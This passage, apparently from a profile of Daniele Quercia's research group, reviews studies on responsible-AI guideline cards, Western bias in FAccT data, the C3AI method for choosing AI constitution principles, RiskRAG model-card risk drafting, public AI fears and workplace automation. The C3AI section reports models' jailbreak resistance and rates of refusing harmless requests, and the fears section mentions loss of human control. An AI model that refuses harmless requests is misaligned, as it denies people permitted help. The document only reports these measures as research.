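Quercia wrote two of the follow-up posts, both undated. In Nokia's *The AI conundrum*, he described how Amazon had begun tracking warehouse workers to enforce social distancing during the pandemic. By his account, the company then realised that the same tool could measure how fast people worked, and used it to push for demanding targets. He concluded that preventing damage is much easier than undoing it, so developers should consider ethics before they build a system.

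The example supports a slightly different conclusion, that AI tools need checks after deployment as well as at the design stage. If Amazon's original purpose was safety, as Quercia wrote, a design review might well have approved the tool, because the harm came from a new use. Nokia's pillars do include enforcement while a system is in operation.

Quercia also presented the three tests from the workplace study as a "moral compass" for AI, which goes further than the evidence. The study described how 131 people judged workplace technologies, but the post states that an AI application is moral if it passes the tests. Being easy to build doesn't make a technology more moral, and a majority can approve of something that harms a minority. The post also attributes the tests to statistical analysis, but the paper derived them from a qualitative reading of participants' explanations.

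In the Nokia post *For AI to thrive, it must put humans first*, Quercia argued that the industry had put technical progress ahead of what people wanted. He referred to calls for a six-month pause in AI training, which places the post in 2023 or later. He wanted AI to assist people, not replace them, and thought developers should judge its success by the happiness it creates. That recalls his happy maps, though he didn't make the connection in the post.

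### From 17 papers to 22 guidelines

Engineers can't work out from general principles alone what to do on a particular day. In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) tried to provide more specific guidance by listing actions for people in different jobs. An earlier version appeared as a preprint in 2023. One of the five researchers, Susanna Kallio, worked at Nokia outside Bell Labs.

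They produced the list in four steps:

1. They chose 17 well-known papers on subjects such as fairness, explainability and the energy used to train AI. This was a starting point and not a systematic search.
2. They extracted 16 techniques and wrote each as a short instruction that began with an active verb. Each instruction described what to do and left open how to do it. Four sources had warned about biased data, for example, and the researchers reduced them to one action: report the characteristics of the dataset.
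3. They revised the list eleven times. AI researchers and developers tried applying it to their own projects and pointed out unclear wording. Standards experts compared it with eight standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and found six gaps, including approval by an ethics committee and the safe shutdown of old systems. That brought the total to 22.
4. They removed technical jargon, gave each guideline an example, and marked which jobs and which stages of a project it applied to.

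For the third step, the paper's introduction mentions ten researchers and engineers and four standards experts, but its detailed account mentions five and two.

The following guidelines, in paraphrase, show how the wording works:

| Guideline | Example | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the intended uses with the relevant people | Describe where and how people will use the system | Designers, engineers, managers |
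| Report how well the system works for different groups | Compare error rates by age, gender and ethnicity | Designers, engineers, managers |
| Assess the environmental impact | Report the hours of computing used in training | Engineers |
| Encourage people to report harm | Provide a contact address and a feedback form | Designers, engineers |

A manager who doesn't know how to calculate an error rate can still ask whether a report on different groups exists. An engineer can choose a suitable measure, such as demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision.

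The title describes the guidelines as "grounded in regulations", but the researchers consulted the EU AI Act only after the list was otherwise complete. Two of them read its 85 articles and matched each guideline to the most relevant ones. The researchers added six guidelines from ISO standards, which are not laws, and none from the Act. They worked from a text that predated the Act's entry into force in August 2024, so the article numbers may not match the final version. The guidelines cover many of the same subjects as the Act, but a company that followed all 22 could still break the law.

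### Testing the cards

Before testing the guidelines, the researchers interviewed ten AI practitioners at a large, unnamed technology company. The practitioners found 22 guidelines too many to take in at once. One wanted a score for how responsible a system was, and another warned that the tool shouldn't make users anxious.

The resulting website presents each guideline as a card with up to two questions. Nokia's *Making Responsible AI development simple through prompt cards* explains it with the example of an AI system that decides who can have a loan. Suppose a developer reaches the card on reporting results for different groups:

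- If the team has already done this, the developer writes down how, and the card goes into a "successfully used" pile.
- If not, the website asks whether the team should do it in a future version. If the developer answers yes and explains how, the card goes into a "should be considered" pile.
- If the developer answers no again, the card goes into an "inapplicable" pile.

At the end the developer gets a summary of the three piles to share with colleagues.

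Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers from the same company then tried the website. In interviews, they said the guidelines were usable in different jobs and grounded in current regulation. Constantinides and colleagues also concluded that the cards encouraged people to think about ethics early in a project.

This is reasonable evidence that people in one company could understand the cards. It is weaker evidence about regulation, since an engineer or designer can't necessarily tell whether a guideline reflects the law. According to Nokia's post, a then-ongoing study of more than 15 AI experts found the cards as effective as checklists, the usual method. That is a modest result, since the same post says developers often go through checklists without proper attention.

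### Who can act on a warning

Critics often say that such toolkits leave staff without the power to act on what they find. *RAI Guidelines* touches on this problem in its review of earlier research, mentioning that practitioners often lack strong support from their organisations.

Suppose the developer of the loan system discovers a week before launch that it wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. The card has worked as intended, but the developer may have no authority to delay the launch. The website would file the problem under "should be considered". If a manager has ruled out ever fixing it, the developer would truthfully answer no to both questions, and the website would file the guideline as "inapplicable", just as it would a guideline that doesn't apply to the system.

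By my count, 21 of the 22 guidelines apply to engineers, 16 to designers and only 12 to managers and executives. The guideline on encouraging people to report harm applies to designers and engineers but not to managers, even though managers have the most influence over what happens to someone who complains. Approval by an ethics committee could give staff real support, but only if the committee can stop a project.

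A usability test can't answer this criticism, because it only measures whether people understand a tool and find it helpful. All 14 participants could have praised the cards without being able to change a product. A better test would follow projects over months and record how often a warning led to a change, a delay or a cancellation, and who made the decision.

### Whose data AI ethics relies on

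The group also examined its own research community. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) checked whether the FAccT conference had the same bias as psychology towards participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, whom psychologists call WEIRD. People from these countries make up about 12% of the world's population but most of the participants in psychology studies.

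They reviewed all 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that used data about people whose country they could identify. Of these, 84% relied only on participants from Western countries, and 63% only on those from the United States. The Western share was larger than at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers.

To compare countries of different sizes, the researchers calculated a ratio:

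ψ = (country's share of papers) / (country's share of world population)

A ratio of 1 means that a country appears in the papers in proportion to its population. For example, a country with 4% of the world's people that appears in 20% of the papers has a ratio of 5. One with 18% of the people and 2% of the papers has a ratio of about 0.11.

Americans made up 93.6% of participants, but the researchers counted a dataset's participants again each time another paper used it. A German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants appeared in 13 papers, so it counted as 13,000 participants. The researchers did this deliberately to show how much the field depended on a few popular datasets, so the figure measures reliance on American data rather than the number of different people studied.

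Septiandri and colleagues recommended collecting more data from under-represented populations, because the papers that added variety were those whose authors had run their own interviews or surveys. The advice also applied to Quercia's group, whose workplace study, released as a preprint eight months before the conference, had used only U.S. participants.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Quercia and his co-authors had five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer the World Values Survey, and compared the models' answers with people's. They also used another model, with manual checks, to test whether models that matched the values of less WEIRD populations gave more answers that violated human rights.

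## AI constitutions, risk reports, work and a chair in Turin, 2024 to 2026

Survey questions can show which values a language model's answers reflect, but developers also need a way to choose those values. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a constitution, a set of principles in plain language. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) describe its two stages in *Living constitutions*. Developers first have the model revise its answers to fit the constitution, and train it on the revisions. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. An AI judge applies the constitution to decide which answers are better, so developers need fewer human ratings. People can also read a constitution and dispute its principles, which is hard to do when the values are implicit in thousands of ratings.

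Someone has to decide which principles to include in an AI constitution, and training a separate model to test each candidate would cost too much. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko et al., 2025) proposed a way to compare principles before training and to check afterwards whether the model follows them. Yara Kyrychenko, of the University of Cambridge, did the work at Nokia Bell Labs with Ke Zhou, Edyta Bogucka and Quercia.

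### From 495 items to 185 principles

The researchers collected 495 items from earlier AI research and the social sciences, including the 58 items in Anthropic's constitution, suggestions from the American public, and statements from a psychological theory of human values. They cut these to 185 by dropping a constitution that others had edited from the public's suggestions, and by keeping only the 20 suggestions that people agreed with most and the 20 they disagreed with most.

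They then used a language model to turn each item into an instruction for choosing between two answers. A rule against sharing personal data, for example, became "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". They checked the results by hand and corrected about one in nine.

The test used 1,800 conversations from five datasets. Each conversation contained a user's message, two answers and a record of which answer people preferred. For every conversation and every principle, the researchers used Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, to pick the answer that best fitted the principle. The principle scored 1 if the model picked the answer people preferred and 0 if it didn't, which gave 333,000 scores in total.

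On average, the choices matched what people liked 57.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%, so none was a good guide on its own. An instruction to choose the better answer, which barely counts as a principle, had the best result for any one type of conversation, 68.5% in those about being helpful.

### What "27% more likely" means

Positive wording, such as "most reliable", agreed with people more often than negative wording, such as "least unreliable". The odds ratio was 1.27, which the paper describes as "27% more likely". That overstates the effect, because the ratio compares odds (the chance of agreement divided by the chance of disagreement), not probabilities.

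Starting from the average of 57.8%, the calculation is:

1. The odds of agreement are 0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37.
2. Multiplying by 1.27 gives 1.74.
3. Converting back to a probability gives 1.74 / 2.74 = 63.5%.

The gain is about 6 percentage points. A 27% increase in agreement itself would have raised it from 57.8% to 73.4%. This example is approximate because the 57.8% already includes the positive principles. Principles about actions also did better than principles about character traits, but the difference was little more than one percentage point (an odds ratio of 0.95 for traits).

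### Finding principles that overlap

If two principles in an AI constitution nearly always lead to the same answer, one of them is redundant. For example, if "least harmful" and "least dangerous" lead to the same answer in 95 of 100 conversations, while "friendliest" matches each of them in about half, the constitution needs "friendliest" and only one of the other two.

Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for such overlaps with exploratory graph analysis, which psychologists use to shorten questionnaires. It links principles in a network according to how closely the choices based on them correlate. The 185 principles formed six groups. Choices based on the group about ethics, freedoms and rights agreed best with people's choices, and those based on the group about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity agreed least.

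The researchers then removed principles that duplicated others, changed groups when the analysis was repeated, or had weak links to the rest. The method is inexpensive because it only compares the choices that the principles lead to and needs no record of human preferences. But it can therefore keep a principle because it is statistically distinctive, whether or not people want a model to follow it.

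### Fifteen principles against 58

To test a shorter constitution, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model based on Llama-3-8B, one on all 58 of Anthropic's principles and the other on 15 chosen through the network analysis. They trained both on 11,230 conversations from a dataset about avoiding harm. The table compares them with the original model.

| Test | Original model | All 58 principles | 15 principles |
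|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks, or tricks to get round safety training (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter constitution did clearly better on jailbreaks and slightly worse on misuse. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the small differences may be due to chance. There was also no model trained on 15 randomly chosen principles, so it's impossible to tell whether using network analysis to choose the principles helped or whether any short list would have worked.

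### Safer, but not more faithful

The researchers also checked whether the models followed each principle. For 300 new messages, they asked a separate copy of Llama-3-8B whether the fine-tuned model's answer or the original model's better fitted each of the 58 principles. On average, the fine-tuned models won less than half of the comparisons, with 45.5% for the model with 58 principles and 45.9% for the one with 15.

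They did best on negative principles about caution, such as avoiding aggression (about 63%) or medical advice (62% to 63%). They did worst on broad principles, most of them positive, such as putting humanity first (about 24%). This test measured whether training makes a model's own answers fit a principle, while the earlier one measured whether a principle helps a judge pick the answer that people prefer. The results seem reversed but are compatible, because a principle can be useful for judging answers and still be hard to teach.

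Kyrychenko and colleagues suggested that models find clear rules about actions easier to follow because, unlike people, they can't adapt a rule to its context. A simpler explanation is that the training data included conversations about avoiding harm, which probably taught the models to be cautious. Cautious answers are rarely aggressive but often unfriendly, and the model with 15 principles won only 23% of its comparisons on friendliness. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest-scoring principle, which was about ethical sensitivity, was worded negatively.

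### How far to trust the result

Llama-3-8B was the judge throughout, and the fine-tuned models were versions of it. The researchers acknowledged that another judge might give different results. They had tested this one on 50 examples of their own, each with an answer that fitted a principle and one that didn't. The judge picked the fitting answer 90% of the time, but it still picked that answer 77% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. The researchers said this was because many principles also applied to the other questions. The judge may also have often chosen the answer that looked better in general, whatever the principle.

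The training was also simpler than Anthropic's method, with no revision of answers and no reinforcement learning. Much larger models may follow abstract principles better, so the result on positive and negative wording supports testing a constitution after training but doesn't establish a rule for writing one.

Direct attempts to repeat or dispute C3AI are hard to find. In *Beyond Preferences*, a Duke University study, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) examined the related question of how to derive principles from the reasons people give for their preferences. They trained models on two constitutions and found little difference on standard benchmarks, although one model put more emphasis on ethics and safety. C3AI's two constitutions also gave similar scores for knowledge and mathematics. Bell and colleagues did not repeat C3AI's comparison of positive and negative wording,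 so their study neither confirms nor contradicts it.

C3AI also leaves open what to do when principles conflict. Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking disputed principles as "contested" and keeping the minority's version in the constitution. They argue that a constitution needs the agreement of the people it affects, which a statistical method for removing duplicates can't supply.

### RiskRAG: drafting the warnings developers leave out

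People who build products with an AI model need to know its risks. Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a standard document covering its uses and limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from other cards, leaving 2,672 with their own wording.

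RiskRAG drafts the missing section for a developer to edit. The researchers worked out what it should contain with 16 developers, then built a tool that works as follows:

1. It finds the cards of similar models, along with real incidents involving models that do the same kind of task. The incidents come from a database of 649 cases.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, turns this material into short descriptions of risks and adapts them to the new model.
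3. The tool links each risk to likely uses of the model and to ways of reducing it.
4. It puts risks higher on the list if they affect more uses or have already caused harm.

The researchers tested the first steps on popular models whose cards already described risks. The tool found about three-quarters of the risks on those cards, but only a fifth of the risks it produced were on the cards. Rao and colleagues argued that many of the extra risks were real and that the developers had missed them, and a manual check of ten models supported this. The tool does make mistakes, such as warning that one model might create misleading images when the model could only read images.

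In the first study, 50 developers each wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for use in recruitment, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the original card. In the second, people chose between two models for a media company. Most in each group preferred RiskRAG: 58% of the 38 developers, 63% of the 40 designers and 70% of the 37 media professionals. Developers and designers also explained their choices better after reading its reports.

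It is unknown whether participants made better choices, because the researchers deliberately picked models with no right answer between them. The researchers also credit RiskRAG with making people more cautious. Participants' confidence fell further after its reports than after ordinary cards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the public fears

RiskRAG takes its risks from developers and reports of past incidents, while *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) draws on the views of the public. It compares the views of 330 Americans, who matched the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI.

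Participants described their own hopes and fears, read some of the influencers' views, and then cast ten votes each on what they would spend money on. Each vote was a choice between two of 40 hopes and fears taken from the influencers' interviews, and each item came up about 165 times.

This study bears on a central debate in AI safety over how much attention loss of control and human extinction deserve compared with harms already happening. The public ranked keeping AI under human oversight third out of 40 and preventing it from destroying humanity sixth. Removing bias from hiring came 30th, and preventing strict regulation from slowing AI down came last. But the public didn't give high priority to preventing every extreme risk, since stopping the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th.

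When participants described their fears in their own words, they wrote most often about jobs. Loss of control was not among the five main themes. The ranking therefore shows which of the influencers' concerns the public thought most important, not which concerns people would have raised themselves. Participants averaged 0.8 on a scale from −10 for pure fear to 10 for pure hope, so they were not especially gloomy.

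To compare the two groups, the researchers calculated a misalignment score:

*M* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the number of times a group of influencers mentioned item *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the item's position in the public's ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. If a group mentioned an item ranked at 0.1 three times and an item ranked at 0.9 once, its score would be (0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. Chance would produce a score of 0.5. Influencers under 38 were closest to the public, followed by academics and people who weren't billionaires. Older influencers were furthest from the public.

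The interviews are a weak basis for this comparison because *Time* tailored its questions to each person's achievements. Someone who never mentioned extinction may not have been asked about it. The paper also suggests that influencers call for regulation to draw attention away from making money, but interviews like these can't establish a motive. The paper contradicts itself on gender, describing men as less hopeful than women in the results but more hopeful in the discussion.

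### Which tasks AI reaches, and which ones workers would give away

Two studies in 2026 examined jobs, the public's most common fear about AI. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 202 American workers rated 171 computer-based tasks that they knew well from their own occupations. The researchers used patents to estimate each task's exposure to AI, meaning how far current or near-term systems could do the task or speed it up, and compared exposure with the workers' ratings.

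Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. Tasks that give people a sense of agency or happiness may therefore be more exposed to AI than others, contrary to the common idea that automation mainly takes over routine work. However, patents show what inventors are working on, which employers may not use, and workers may enjoy a task just as much with AI's help.

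The study also found a gap between what workers want from AI and what developers plan to build. The 197 developers surveyed emphasised polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones.

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) examined which tasks workers would hand over to AI agents. The researchers drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider pointless. Workers rated each task on five statements, such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

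The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase, on a five-point scale, in the wish to hand the task over. Workers also thought AI would need less human help with such tasks, though this reflects their opinion rather than a test of what AI can do.

The two results are compatible because one concerns which tasks AI can do and the other which tasks workers want it to do. One nurse in the second study found purpose in interpreting diagnostic tests but much less in recording vital signs. For that nurse, a hospital that bought AI to interpret the tests and left the nurse to record vital signs would have automated the wrong part of the job.

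But the second study isn't independent support for the first. Both had 202 workers and 171 tasks, chosen in the same way, so they almost certainly used the same survey. Each task had fewer than four ratings on average. Ghia and colleagues also warned that a task can feel pointless and still matter, as legal paperwork often does.

### The chair and lab in Turin

Davide Ghia, who led the second study, is one of two doctoral students Politecnico di Torino lists under Quercia's supervision. Ghia started in 2025 and Gabriele Agosta in 2026. Quercia is a full professor in the Department of Control and Computer Engineering and belongs to the university's data science centre, SmartData@PoliTO.

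His teaching has moved closer to his research. In 2024/25 he taught a course on designing and presenting technology, and a data science module for georesources engineering students. In 2025/26 he added a bachelor's course on AI's effect on occupations, and in 2026/27 one on the systemic risks of AI.

In 2025 he also advertised three-year doctoral posts at a responsible AI lab at the university, according to lightnews.app, a website that copies posts from the social network Bluesky. The topics were responsible AI, computational social science, climate, the future of work and, in keeping with his earlier research, the use of AI in cities. The lab's size and founding date are unclear.

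The lab was also the contact for a 17-hour doctoral course in May and June 2026, which Politecnico di Torino announced in *Trustworthy AI Agents for Human-Centered Social Impact*. Two visiting researchers gave the lectures. Yvonne Rogers of University College London covered social robots and health chatbots, and Fabrício Benevenuto of the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil covered political advertising and misinformation. Quercia ran the final test.

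### Is he still at Nokia?

Sources differ on whether Quercia is still affiliated with Nokia Bell Labs. The bibliography page *Daniele Quercia*, whose latest entries date from December 2025, lists it as a former affiliation. A study by Ranjit and colleagues, published in April 2026, lists both Nokia and Turin as his affiliations. A June 2026 study by Ghia and colleagues lists only Nokia, with a Nokia email address, even though its first author is his student in Turin.

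The two papers are better evidence than the bibliography page, because they are more recent and researchers normally supply their own affiliations. So Quercia seems to have kept a link with Nokia until at least June 2026, alongside his chair. It's less clear what the link involves, because papers sometimes list the institution where the work began, and his undated profile at Nokia Bell Labs gives a second title, research manager.

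King's College London still lists his chair there too, but none of the five papers from 2025 and 2026 described above gives King's as his affiliation.
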